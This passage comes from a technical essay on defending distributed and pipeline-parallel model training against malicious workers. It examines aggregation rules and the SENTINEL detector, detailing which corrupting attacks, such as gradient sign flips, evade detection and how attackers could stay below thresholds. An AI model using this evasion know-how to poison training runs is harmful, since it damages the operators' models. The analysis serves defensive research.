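In *Phocas*, Xie (2018) makes the related criticism that rules using Euclidean distance become worse at distinguishing hostile gradients from honest ones as the dimension grows. One remedy is to check each entry separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a rule called Bulyan, which first uses a rule such as Krum to select a set of messages and then, for each entry, averages the selected values closest to their median. This excludes an error of 1,000 standard deviations in one entry. Bulyan reduces how far an attacker can shift any single entry by a factor of order √d, from 10 to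 about 0.01 in the example. It needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so fewer than a quarter can be malicious.

Bulyan prevents large errors in a few entries, but it still allows a small shift in every entry. Together these shifts can be large, since an error of 0.01 in each of a million entries has a Euclidean length of 10.

### Four attacks and the room they use

Between 2019 and 2021, four papers turned these gaps into attacks that became standard tests for defences under data parallelism.

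The small-shift attack, which Gilad Baruch and colleagues published in 2019 as "A Little Is Enough", keeps every entry of the malicious message close to the honest mean. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, describes it as an interval around that mean:

|gⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ z · σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for entry j, and z depends on how many workers are malicious, because a larger group can shift the aggregate further. For example, if 20 of 100 workers all send values above the honest ones, the coordinate-wise median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest values to the 62.5th. For normally distributed values, that is a shift of 0.32 standard deviations. With 40 malicious workers, the shift can reach 0.97. These shifts don't depend on how extreme the malicious values are, so the attackers gain nothing by sending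 conspicuous ones.

In the example, a shift of 0.32 standard deviations is enough to do damage. It lowers an entry by 0.0032, but the honest mean is only 0.002, so the typical result is −0.0012 and training moves in the wrong direction.

Cong Xie and colleagues described this kind of reversal in 2019 and called it inner-product manipulation. Most robust aggregation rules guarantee that their output F is within some distance r of the true mean gradient g:

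‖F − g‖ ≤ r

As *SoK* explains, this doesn't guarantee that F and g have a positive inner product, which is what makes the loss fall. The inner product is certain to be positive only if r is smaller than ‖g‖. If g has length 2 and r is 3, the output −g/2 is exactly 3 away from g, so it satisfies the bound, but it points in the opposite direction. A bound that was small enough early in training can be too large later, because the mean gradient shrinks as the model improves and the noise may not.

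FLTrust, a later defence by Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues, checks the direction of each client's update. The server computes its own gradient on a small trusted dataset and weights each update by its cosine similarity with that gradient, or by zero if the cosine is negative. This removes updates that point the wrong way, provided the server's data is representative. Updates that point only slightly the right way still get a small positive weight.

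In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a direction opposed to honest progress and looks for the largest step in that direction that the aggregation rule will accept. For Krum, the malicious message's score must be no higher than any honest message's. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) calls full knowledge of the honest updates a strong and impractical assumption. This objection applies only to the strongest version of the attack, because the same paper also describes a version with partial knowledge, in which the attackers estimate what they need from updates they computed honestly on their own machines.

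Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr generalised this approach in 2021. One of their attacks, Min-Sum, requires the malicious message g to be no further from the honest messages, in total, than the most distant honest message is:

Σⱼ ‖g − gⱼ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

In the example, a malicious message with no noise satisfies this condition with a shift of length up to about 10, more than three times the shift in the original attack. Honest workers' distance comes from noise they can't avoid, but an attacker can leave out the noise and use that distance for a harmful shift. However, 20 identical messages without noise have a pairwise correlation of 1, so even FoolsGold would detect them. An attacker who does more harm within the limit on one statistic often becomes easier to detect with another.

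### Looking for a common direction

Checking a message's entries one at a time misses small errors that are consistent across a million entries. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) calls the result a curse of dimensionality, in which the final error of many robust methods grows with the number of parameters. Methods from high-dimensional statistics do better by checking all the entries together.

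*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches by their maximum bias, which is the furthest attackers can move the result from the honest mean. The bound on this bias grows with √d for the median and the trimmed mean, but not for filters that examine the directions in which messages vary.

Such a filter finds the direction along which the messages are most spread out. It then removes messages at random, with a higher probability for those further from the average along that direction, and repeats. For a fraction ε of the workers to move the average by δ, each must shift its message by about δ/ε, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, δ is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, so the shift adds about 1.8. Among 100 honest messages, the largest variance in any direction is about 1, so the attackers' direction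 stands out even though each of their messages looks ordinary.

Older filters stop when the largest variance falls below a fixed threshold. This requires an estimate of the variance among honest messages, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just under it. Lee and colleagues' version, RandEigen, stops when the largest variance no longer changes between repetitions. It also compresses the messages with a random projection before looking for the direction of largest variance, which made it more than 300 times faster than an older filter on vectors with about 9,000 entries.

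One experiment used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Under an attack designed for filters with fixed thresholds, RandEigen kept accuracy at 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without an attack. Two older filters ended at 9.8% and 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, RandEigen reached 76.8% and the older filters about 10%. In a test on a language model, RandEigen reached 92.66% and the older filters 43.66% and 47.12%.

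These results are impressive, but the attack was adapted only to the older filters and did not target RandEigen's own stopping rule. The older filters were also at a disadvantage because they had to process the gradients in blocks of 1,000 entries to save memory, so their theoretical guarantee no longer held.

RandEigen's guarantee is also weaker than "independent of the dimension" suggests. It limits the bias to √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the honest spread, for ε up to 1/12. At ε = 1/12, the multiplier is about 116. In the example, the honest spread among 100 messages is about 1, so the guarantee allows a bias of about 116, although an honest message is only 10 from the mean. The honest spread also grows with the dimension when there are far more parameters than workers, as in any large model. The case for RandEigen therefore depends on the experiments. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that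 some attacks might succeed without biasing any single step very much, and leave these outside the scope of their work.

### The same attacks in 2026

*FedIDM* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against much larger groups of attackers. Each round of its CIFAR-10 experiment used 50 of 250 clients, which had different mixtures of data. In half of the 1,000 rounds, half of the participants were malicious. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified. Random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify 90%.

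| Defence | Small shift | Optimised, fixed direction | Optimised, direction depends on the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 88.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.7% | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 36.9% | 34.0% | 76.2% |
| FedIDM | 14.1% | 13.9% | 13.8% |

Multi-Krum, which averages several of the messages that Krum scores best, did worse than plain averaging against the small shift. It probably kept the attackers' messages and discarded honest ones because the coordinated attackers' messages were closer to each other than those from honest clients with varied data. But these rules assume that attackers are a minority, so the test provides little evidence of how the rules perform against a smaller group of attackers.

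The two defences that did best use a reference that doesn't come from the clients' updates. FLTrust uses a trusted dataset. In FedIDM, the clients produce small synthetic datasets, and the server corrects suspicious labels in them and trains on the result to get a reference update. The server then discards client updates that point away from the reference or cause high losses on the synthetic data. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the attacks to these checks, so the nearly identical error rates in the last row may overstate how well FedIDM would do against an attacker who knew the defence.

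*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradient statistics with a test of each model's behaviour. The server gives every client the same small dataset to include in its training, then runs each returned model on that dataset and compares its confidence with a reference model's. A poisoned model tends to be less confident. Jiang and colleagues report that this works even when 90% of clients are malicious and every round includes seven kinds of attack, which no rule based on comparing clients could achieve.

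FedGuard measures a model's behaviour, which is closer to what the operator cares about than the length or angle of an update, but it reduces that behaviour to two numbers: the average squared difference in confidence over all classes and the average difference for the correct class. It computes both on inputs that every client has seen. A model that behaved normally on those inputs and badly on others would have normal scores, and backdoored models are designed to behave in roughly this way.

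### When another statistic helps

Adding a statistic helps if it responds to a harmful change that the existing statistics miss. The cosine with the mean gradient is a good example. In the original attack, it is about 0.20 for an honest worker and −0.10 for an attacker, so a detector with a good reference would separate them easily. To pass, a shift would have to be nearly at right angles to the mean gradient, which would greatly reduce the immediate damage to the loss. Attackers could still plant a backdoor or slowly push the parameters in such a direction. Honest workers with unusual data would also have lower cosines, so the threshold would have to be lower.

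The mean of a message's entries, one of the statistics in TinyGuard, helps much less. If the attackers raised every entry by 0.003, the mean would rise by 0.003, which is 300 times its standard deviation among honest messages, and the detector would catch them. But they raise half of the entries and lower the other half, so the mean stays the same. Checking the mean rules out raising every entry, along with other badly unbalanced patterns of increases and decreases, but leaves an enormous number of balanced ones.

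Adding an uninformative statistic can make a detector worse. Suppose ten statistics each wrongly flag 1% of honest messages, independently of each other, and the detector flags a message if any one of them is abnormal. The detector will wrongly flag 9.6% of honest messages. To bring that back to 1%, the designer has to reduce each statistic's false-positive rate to about 0.1%, which for a normally distributed statistic means raising the threshold from 2.6 to 3.3 standard deviations. The attacker can then deviate 28% further on each informative statistic without being flagged.

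Requiring two abnormal statistics before flagging anyone has the opposite effect. If each wrongly flags 10% of honest messages, the pair together flags only 1%, but an attacker now has to keep only one of them normal. FLTracer uses both kinds of rule. It flags a client if any of four features is abnormal:

- the signs of the entries
- the rank of each entry among all clients
- the model's final layer
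- the earlier layers

For the earlier layers, though, FLTracer usually requires a client to differ abnormally both from other clients and from its own past. Zhang and colleagues report that it detected 96.88% of malicious clients on average and flagged 2.67% of honest ones when clients had different data. Each feature catches different attacks. For example, reversing every sign shows up in the first feature, while mislabelled training data shows up mainly in the third.

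*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) makes the strongest case for using many statistics. Its detector, MESAS, applies six in sequence. Whenever a statistical test finds an anomaly, MESAS removes the smaller cluster of models, and it repeats the process until no test finds one. The six statistics affect each other, and the paper claims that an attacker cannot optimise them all at once. This is too strong if taken literally, because six conditions on millions of parameters leave many solutions, including every honest update. More plausibly, the remaining solutions do less harm. In the example, a detector that measures only distance allows a shift of 10, and adding pairwise correlation reduces this to 0.7 for attackers with independent noise.

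How much harm an attacker can do while keeping its statistics normal depends on how well the statistics are chosen and how similar the honest workers' gradients are. Adding more statistics would eventually prevent any undetected harm, but only once they determined every entry of the gradient, and by then the detector would have done the worker's calculation itself.

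## A tested case: detecting corrupted activations in pipeline-parallel training

The methods described so far compare gradients that all estimate the same quantity, but the activations in a pipeline don't estimate a common quantity. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave an early account of what this means for security. They point out that many operators can afford only one pipeline, so a stage has no second copy of a message to check against the one it receives. Adding pipelines helps less than it would with gradients, because activations vary more with the data. There are also more messages to check. In a 16-stage pipeline, a batch crosses 15 links going forward and 15 going back, and a worker can tamper with its message at nearly all of them.

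To show the danger, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several language models (trained them further on new text) across six machines. In a fixed share of the steps, one stage either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. Reversing activations in 70% of steps raised the perplexity of OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, from 22.61 to 1,383.81 on abstracts of scientific papers. Reversing them in 30% of steps lowered it to 20.90, slightly better than with no attack. They suspect that the clean model had overfitted, or memorised its training text and so did worse on new text. If so, the clean runs are a poor baseline for small effects but good enough to show a sixtyfold increase.

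### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues propose giving each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. Suppose A, B and C are consecutive stages, and B multiplies its input by 3. A sends 4 to B, and B sends C both its input, 4, and its output, 12. C multiplies 4 by 3 and gets 12, so the message passes. If B sends −12 instead, C detects the mismatch. B could also send a false input of −4 with the −12, which would make the multiplication correct. To prevent this, A also sends its output directly to C, which detects that the two inputs differ.

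When C raises an alarm, A, B or C could be at fault, since A might have sent different values to B and C, or C might have raised a false alarm. Lu and colleagues therefore route the messages through a trusted server, which rules out A. The server skips both B and C for that step and passes the data straight to the next stage.

They say this strategy detects attacks with 100% probability, but they support the figure by argument and did not measure it separately. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious. If A and B cooperate, A can send −4 to both B and C, and B can correctly compute −12 without reporting the error. C then finds no mismatch. The copies also have to stay identical to the originals. In an earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), Lu, Yuan and colleagues explain that they trained without dropout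 for this reason. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, and a copy would switch off different parts.

The main drawback is that every worker also has to run its predecessor's layers, which slows training. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed of a duplicated run at 6,483 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 12,966 for their own method. The first figure is exactly half the second, and they describe the comparison as conceptual, so they probably calculated the first figure rather than measuring it.

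### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research presented in March 2026, avoids the duplicate work. It places a trusted machine called a verifier between each pair of stages, and every activation and activation gradient passes through it. The verifier only measures how far each message is from a running average, so it holds no layers of the model and can run on an ordinary processor. Some systems for training over the internet, such as SWARM, already have coordinating machines that relay messages between stages and could take on the checks. At the cloud prices in the paper, a coordinating machine costs about $0.15 an hour, while a worker with a graphics card costs $1.21.

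The verifier updates the running average m of a stage's messages at each step t:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · (average of the stage's messages at step t)

In the main experiment, β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. If the running average for one activation entry is 2 and the new activations average 3, the running average moves to 2.1. The verifier leaves flagged messages out of the running average, so a crude attack doesn't contaminate it. In a test with delayed activations, comparing messages only with the current step's average instead of the running average reduced precision to 23%, and training ended at a loss of 6.248, far above the normal 3.8.

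Since each worker in a stage processes different text, the running average describes a typical activation and not the correct one for any particular text. Honest messages always differ from it to some degree, and the verifier has to learn how much is normal. It uses four measures:

- The mean absolute difference, which averages |gⱼ − mⱼ| over all entries of the message g.
- The normalised Euclidean distance, which rescales the message and the running average to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the squared differences between them.
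- The sign-flip share.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the message and the running average onto random directions and measures how differently the projected values are distributed.

The normalised distance equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the message and the running average. It therefore does not depend on the message's scale, and neither does the sign-flip share, but the mean absolute difference would catch a message that is ten times too large.

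For each measure, the verifier keeps the scores of accepted messages from the last 100 steps and calculates their median and their interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the scores. It flags a message with score Γ if

|Γ − median| ≥ k · IQR

If the median is 10, the middle half of the scores runs from 9 to 11, and k is 1.5, the verifier flags scores of 7 or less and of 13 or more. The lower limit helps against attackers who leave out the noise that honest messages contain, because their messages can be suspiciously close to the average. The verifier keeps adjusting k to hold the share of past scores outside the limits near a target, which was 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients in the main experiment. It also keeps each limit at least 15% away from the median for activations and 5% for gradients, so an attacker always has at least that much room, however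 similar the honest messages are.

The verifier needs a sample of normal messages before it can detect corrupted ones, so only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps. When Dolatabadi and colleagues started detection earlier, SENTINEL still found most attackers but also banned many honest workers, because messages change quickly at the start of training.

A flagged message counts towards a ban under the rules described earlier. Verifiers must also avoid blaming honest workers for the effects of an attack. In the earlier example with two stages, a false activation of −6 made an honest worker compute a gradient of +42, and a verifier further along could easily flag that worker as the attacker. The verifier that finds the first anomaly therefore marks the batch as tainted. The others leave that batch out of their averages and don't count anomalies in it against anyone. In the backward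 pass, every affected worker, not just the flagged one, receives the stored average gradient. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage at once, it treats this as a change in the data or the model and clears the flags.

### The main experiment

The main experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on C4, a collection of web text, for 5,000 steps. Each of the 16 layers was a stage with eight workers, for 128 workers in total. Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated these on far fewer graphics processors. Two workers in each stage were malicious, except in the first and last few stages, and they began attacking in groups of six. Each run tested one kind of attack. The table lists selected attacks and the model's final loss on text it had not trained on. With no attack, the loss was 3.819 with SENTINEL and 3.821 without it.

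| Attack | Precision | Recall | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations** | | | | |
| All zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Random values | 100% | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| All signs reversed | 100% | 100% | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 100% | 100% | 3.825 | 4.670 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 88.9% | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Added noise | 84.6% | 91.7% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
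| Invisible noise (99%) | 100% | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| **Activation gradients** | | | | |
| Random values | 100% | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Invisible noise (99%) | 100% | 79.2% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| All signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.982 | 3.994 |
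| 30% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.944 | 3.933 |

SENTINEL found every attacker in 11 of the 12 activation tests, usually about six steps after the attack began, and the final loss was never more than 0.022 above the clean run. Without SENTINEL, some of these attacks destroyed the model, with a loss of 11.761, about what a model gets by giving equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens.

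SENTINEL also caught the most destructive gradient attacks, but it missed every attacker who reversed or randomly flipped the signs of gradients. The paper doesn't give a detailed reason. Activation gradients for different texts probably have little in common, so their running average is close to zero and about equally far from a gradient and its opposite. For example, if the running average is (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and an honest gradient is (3, −2, −1, −4), the mean absolute difference is 2.5, the sign-flip share is 50% and the normalised distance is 2. The reversed gradient, (−3, 2, 1, 4), has the same three scores. I chose these numbers to make the match exact, but the scores will be similar whenever the running average is small and nearly uncorrelated with the messages. Activations probably share more from one text to the next, which would explain why reversing them was so easy to detect.

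### Is the remaining damage negligible?

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks which evade SENTINEL have a negligible effect on training, and support this with a convergence theorem and experiments. But a final loss of 3.990 is harmful by the normal standards of language-model training, even if it looks harmless next to runs that end at 7 or more. When they repeated two of the activation tests with five random seeds, the final loss varied by about 0.004 in one and 0.008 in the other. The undetected sign attacks raised it by between 0.074 and 0.171, at least nine times as much. Perplexity rose from 45.6 to between 49.1 and 54.1.

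The paper's larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.723 after 5,000 clean steps, 0.096 lower than the smaller model. The two runs also differed in batch size and number of layers, so this difference is only a rough guide to the benefit of doubling the number of parameters. Still, three of the four undetected attacks raised the loss by more than 0.096.

SENTINEL did not limit this damage, since the losses were almost the same with and without it. The pattern also held for the other two text collections. On OpenWebText, flipping 1% of gradient signs raised the loss by 0.217, although SENTINEL did ban a few attackers there. It is unclear how the gap would develop in a full training run, because the 5,000 steps covered only about 490 million tokens, fewer than one per parameter.

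Dolatabadi and colleagues also plot more than 75 attack set-ups and find that the more harmful ones are generally easier to detect. This is reassuring about faults and careless attackers, but a detector-aware attacker would look for exceptions, and the sign attacks are one. On all three text collections, flipping 1% of the signs did more damage than flipping 30% or all of them. The paper doesn't explain this result, but it shows that a smaller change to a message isn't always less harmful. None of these attacks used knowledge of SENTINEL, and an informed attacker could copy the best of them, so 0.171 is a lower limit on undetected harm in the main experiment.

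### Mixed attacks and single measures

In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen attack on either activations or gradients. On C4, SENTINEL reached a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 92.3%. If 13 of the 16 stages contained attackers, these rates correspond to banning 36 of the 39 attackers and seven honest workers. The final loss was 3.831, which is 0.010 higher than without attacks. Results on the other two text collections were similar.

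That is a good result against a random mixture of attacks, but real attackers would choose the attack that works. The random mixture helps the defender because SENTINEL catches most of the attacks in it, and the few workers that draw a sign attack do little damage by themselves.

The same test shows how much the four measures depend on each other. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated it with one measure at a time.

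| Measure | Precision | Recall | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip share | 42.9% | 83.3% | 8.882 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 40.0% | 94.4% | 6.332 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.274 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 3.883 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 |

The sliced Wasserstein distance alone caught a larger share of the attackers than all four measures together, yet training still failed. Recall is therefore a poor guide to safety in a pipeline, where a few missed attackers can ruin the run if their attack is destructive enough. The mean absolute difference alone did nearly as well as the full set, so the other three measures mainly helped avoid banning honest workers and catch a few more attackers.

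### Larger and longer runs

Results were more mixed at larger scales. The 1.2-billion-parameter model used 64 workers, with three of eight malicious in each attacked stage. SENTINEL had 100% precision and recall against random values and invisible noise, in both activations and gradients. Against delayed activations, it found every attacker, but its precision was only 37.5%, the same as picking workers at random from the attacked stages. It missed every attacker who added noise, and adding noise to gradients raised the loss from 3.723 to 3.805.

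With 256 workers training the smaller model, SENTINEL found only 25.6% of the attackers who added noise to activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they did little tuning for these two experiments. Better settings might well improve the results, but an operator tuning a new run would not know which attacks to prepare for.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 176 workers ended at a loss of 3.714 under mixed activation attacks, compared with 3.668 without attacks. Detection precision was 94.9% and recall was 68.6%. In runs of 30,000 steps, the 0.6-billion-parameter model finished within 0.010 of its loss without attacks on all three text collections. Half of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious in these runs, but only one attacked at a time.

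The most realistic test used SWARM, with 128 workers on separate rented machines and 32 coordinating machines acting as verifiers. SWARM sends each batch to whichever worker is available, so one undetected attacker can send bad messages to every verifier and distort all their running averages. The verifiers might then flag honest workers throughout the stage. This didn't prevent training in the 2,500-step experiment. Under a mixture of activation and gradient attacks, SENTINEL found two thirds of the attackers and banned no honest workers, while the run without verification failed.

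### The adaptive test

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how SENTINEL worked. Each malicious worker kept its own running average, using the same β as the verifier. Then, instead of its real results, it sent an old copy of this average, shifted towards a fixed target and with random noise added. The copy was 22 steps old for activations and 11 for gradients. At those ages, messages sent since the copy was made account for about 90% of the verifier's average.

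SENTINEL caught every attacker and banned no honest workers. The final loss was 3.835 under the attack on activations and 3.818 under the attack on gradients, compared with 7.776 and 7.777 without verification. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that an attacker's own average reflects only part of what the verifier sees, and that the honest majority determines the rest.

The result supports the limited claim that knowing the form of the reference and the value of β isn't enough to evade SENTINEL. It is much weaker evidence about statistic matching, because the attack used the running average but, as far as the paper describes it, not the four measures or their thresholds. The attack was also far from subtle, since an average over many texts contains almost no information about the text in the current batch, so later stages lose the information they need. This may be why the unverified loss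 was almost the same as the 7.778 that random activations produced. The verifier can detect such a message whether it has little noise, which leaves it unusually close to the running average, or a lot, which puts it unusually far away. The paper doesn't report the size of the noise or the shift, or whether anyone searched for values that would pass.

A stronger test would start from a worker's correct message and search for the most harmful change that keeps all four scores within their limits. SENTINEL might do well on this test, because the four measures together rule out many changes. But in the main experiment, much simpler attacks on gradients did lasting damage undetected, so the adaptive attack was not the best one available. The paper also reports no test of attackers who space out their violations to exploit the forgiveness rule.

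Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL may not generalise to every attack strategy. They focus on attempts to disrupt training and leave other threats to future work, namely backdoors, theft of private data and workers who fake their contributions. SENTINEL checks only what passes between stages, so a run would still need robust aggregation for the averaging within each stage. They combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan and found that training still worked, but the attackers in that test didn't target the averaging.

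### What the results depend on

All these results assume that the verifiers are honest. The operator has to run or at least control them, and every message in the training run passes through them. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that if volunteers ran the verifiers, the system would need some form of authentication, which they leave to future work.

The operator also has to supply trusted workers for the first layer and the last two, because an attacker there could corrupt the input text or the final loss directly, without sending an abnormal message between the middle stages. These are three of 16 stages in the main experiment and three of eight in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The warm-up also requires 1,000 honest steps, which is a fifth of a 5,000-step run but would be a much smaller part of a long one. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that an operator could begin with a single trusted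 pipeline and open the run to the public once training is stable. For a 40-layer model with eight workers per layer, the operator would then own 12.5% of the workers.

An honest majority in every stage is harder to guarantee. The experiments placed exactly two or three attackers among the eight workers in each attacked stage, whereas a real operator doesn't know who the attackers are and can only assign workers at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment gives every stage an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers b satisfies

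b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers in each. For 13 stages of eight workers and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is negative, so the guarantee doesn't cover a run of this size even with a single attacker. The bound is cautious, but the problem is real. If each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, the chance that a given stage of eight has four or more attackers is about 11%, and the chance that at least one of 13 stages does is about 79%. To guarantee honest majorities with 95% probability under the formula, the operator would need at least 45 workers per stage.

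Finally, the attackers in most of these tests barely coordinated. In the main experiment, only a quarter of them began at the same time. When Dolatabadi and colleagues varied this share in a test with invisible noise, SENTINEL remained effective until more than 60% of the attackers acted together, and then it began to flag many more honest workers. Even in that test, the attackers coordinated only their timing. They didn't split a harmful change so that each worker's part looked normal, as the colluding workers did in the earlier gradient example.

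## How much harm fits below the threshold

Every detector misses some attacks, so its designers need a reason to think that the missed ones don't matter. The usual reason is that an attack too small to detect is also too small to do much harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue this for SENTINEL and support it with a theorem. The argument rests on four claims:

- A message that passes the detector is close to the correct one.
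- A small error in a message has a small effect on the model.
- Small effects don't build up over many steps.
- A model whose final loss is close to normal is sound.

All four are plausible, but each can fail, and some fail in ordinary conditions.

### What SENTINEL's theorem proves

The theorem connects the detector's threshold, τ, to the state of the model after long training. It assumes that the threshold is fixed and that malicious workers are a minority in every stage.

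The proof starts with the detector. Suppose malicious workers make up a share q of a stage, and each changes its activations by a vector of length at most ε. The running average then moves by at most qε. The proof also assumes that a score never changes by more than K times the combined change in the message and the running average, where K is a constant. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz.) The attack therefore changes the score by at most K(1 + q)ε. If τ is the change that the detector tolerates on top of an honest message's usual score, the attack passes whenever

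ε ≤ τ / (K(1 + q))

The proof then follows the false activations through the later stages. It assumes that each stage can enlarge an error by at most some factor. Multiplying these factors together, and including the sensitivity of the attacked stage's own parameters, gives an overall amplification A. The error in that stage's gradient is then at most

ζ = q · A · τ / (K(1 + q))

Finally, the proof works out what an error of up to ζ at every step does to gradient descent with momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. The loss must have a lower bound L\* and a gradient that changes at a limited rate, and the gradients' random noise must have a mean of zero and a variance of at most σ². If the loss starts at L₀, then over T steps

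average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ (L₀ − L\*) / (αT) + (C · ζ² + D · σ²) / α

where α, C and D depend on the step size, the momentum and the smoothness of the loss. The first term fades as training continues and the second remains. Training therefore reaches a region where the gradient is small, and the attack's contribution to the size of that region is proportional to the threshold.

For plain gradient descent, the noise term in this formula shrinks with the step size, but the attack term doesn't. With very small steps and the most favourable constants, the attack term comes to ζ². Operators usually reduce the step size towards the end of training so that random errors average out, but this doesn't remove a consistent bias.

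The theorem doesn't strictly cover SENTINEL's experiments, which used adaptive thresholds and a different optimiser, AdamW. Gaps like this are common in machine-learning theory, but the part of the proof about detection has a more serious problem.

### Passing the detector doesn't mean being close

The first inequality shows that small changes pass the detector, but the theorem needs the converse, that any change which passes is small. Dolatabadi and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and write that a worker can stay undetected "only if" its change is within the limit. This doesn't follow, because K sets a maximum on how much a score can change but no minimum.

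A detector that measures only the norm and tolerates a difference of 0.1 can miss a change of length 8. The reference from the earlier table, (2, 2, −2, 2), and its negation, (−2, −2, 2, −2), both have a norm of 4, so the detector passes a message that replaces one with the other. The norm never changes by more than the length of the change in the message, so K is 1 and the supposed limit on undetected changes is at most 0.1.

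The definition of K leads to the same conclusion. If a score never changes by more than the change in its inputs, it also never changes by more than 10 times that amount, so K = 10 is as valid as K = 1. Using 10 would make the supposed limit ten times smaller without improving the detector.

A detector can limit how far a false message is from the correct one only if its statistic responds to every large change, as SENTINEL's mean absolute difference does. If the two messages each differ from the running average by an average of at most u per entry, they differ from each other by at most 2u. However, this limit depends on how far honest messages normally are from the running average, which can be much more than the detector's margin for error. In the earlier example of a gradient that has the same scores as its reverse, both are 2.5 from the running average and 5 from each other, so the reversed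 gradient is as far from the correct one as the limit allows.

The sign-flip share violates the theorem's assumption in another way. An entry that moves from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the share as much as one that moves from 5 to −5, so no finite K satisfies the assumption.

Even a correct limit on the size of undetected changes would poorly predict the harm they do, because flipping 1% of a gradient's signs damaged the model more than flipping all of them.

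### Small errors can have large effects

The effect of a small error depends partly on the amplification A, which is a product of factors from many stages. Suppose an attacker is in the second of 16 stages. If each of the 14 later stages enlarges the error by 50%, it ends up 292 times as large. If each shrinks it by 10%, less than a quarter of it remains. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't estimate these factors for a real model, so we know from the theorem that the remaining harm is proportional to the threshold, but not whether it is small. They point out that early stages are usually more vulnerable, and suggest stricter thresholds for stages with more amplification.

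The theorem also leaves out some of the damage, because ζ measures only the error in the gradient of the attacker's own stage. False activations also corrupt the gradients of the stages that receive them, as in the two-stage example at the start, so a complete bound would have to include the errors in every later stage.

Tests with random errors don't show how much harm an attacker can do below the threshold, because an attacker can choose the most harmful errors. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied trained models run across several machines. They found that deliberately chosen errors no larger than ordinary rounding differences can ruin a model's output, while random errors of the same size have almost no effect.

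In training, there is a further reason why a small gradient error can have a large effect. Consider a model with one parameter x and the loss

f(x) = (L/2) · (x − x\*)²

where x\* is the best value and L is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The true gradient is L(x − x\*). If attackers add a constant bias b to it, training stops moving when

L(x − x\*) + b = 0

so the parameter settles at a distance of b/L from the best value. The following table shows the result for a bias of 0.01.

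| Curvature L | Distance from the best value | Size of the true gradient there | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

SENTINEL's theorem limits the squared gradient, which is 0.0001 in both rows, so the limit applies equally to a parameter that is 0.1 away from its best value and one that is 10 away. Dolatabadi and colleagues informally describe the theorem as limiting how far undetected attackers can move the solution, but distance doesn't appear in the formal result.

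Short experiments can also miss this damage. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter in the first row nearly reaches its new position within 500 steps, but the one in the second row has moved only 3.9 of its 10 units after 5,000 steps, the length of most of SENTINEL's tests.

Low curvature helps the defenders because the model can move a long way in that direction without much increase in training loss. Large neural networks have many such directions. Moving along them may be harmless, but it may also change behaviour that the training loss hardly measures.

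### A fixed shift adds up over many rounds

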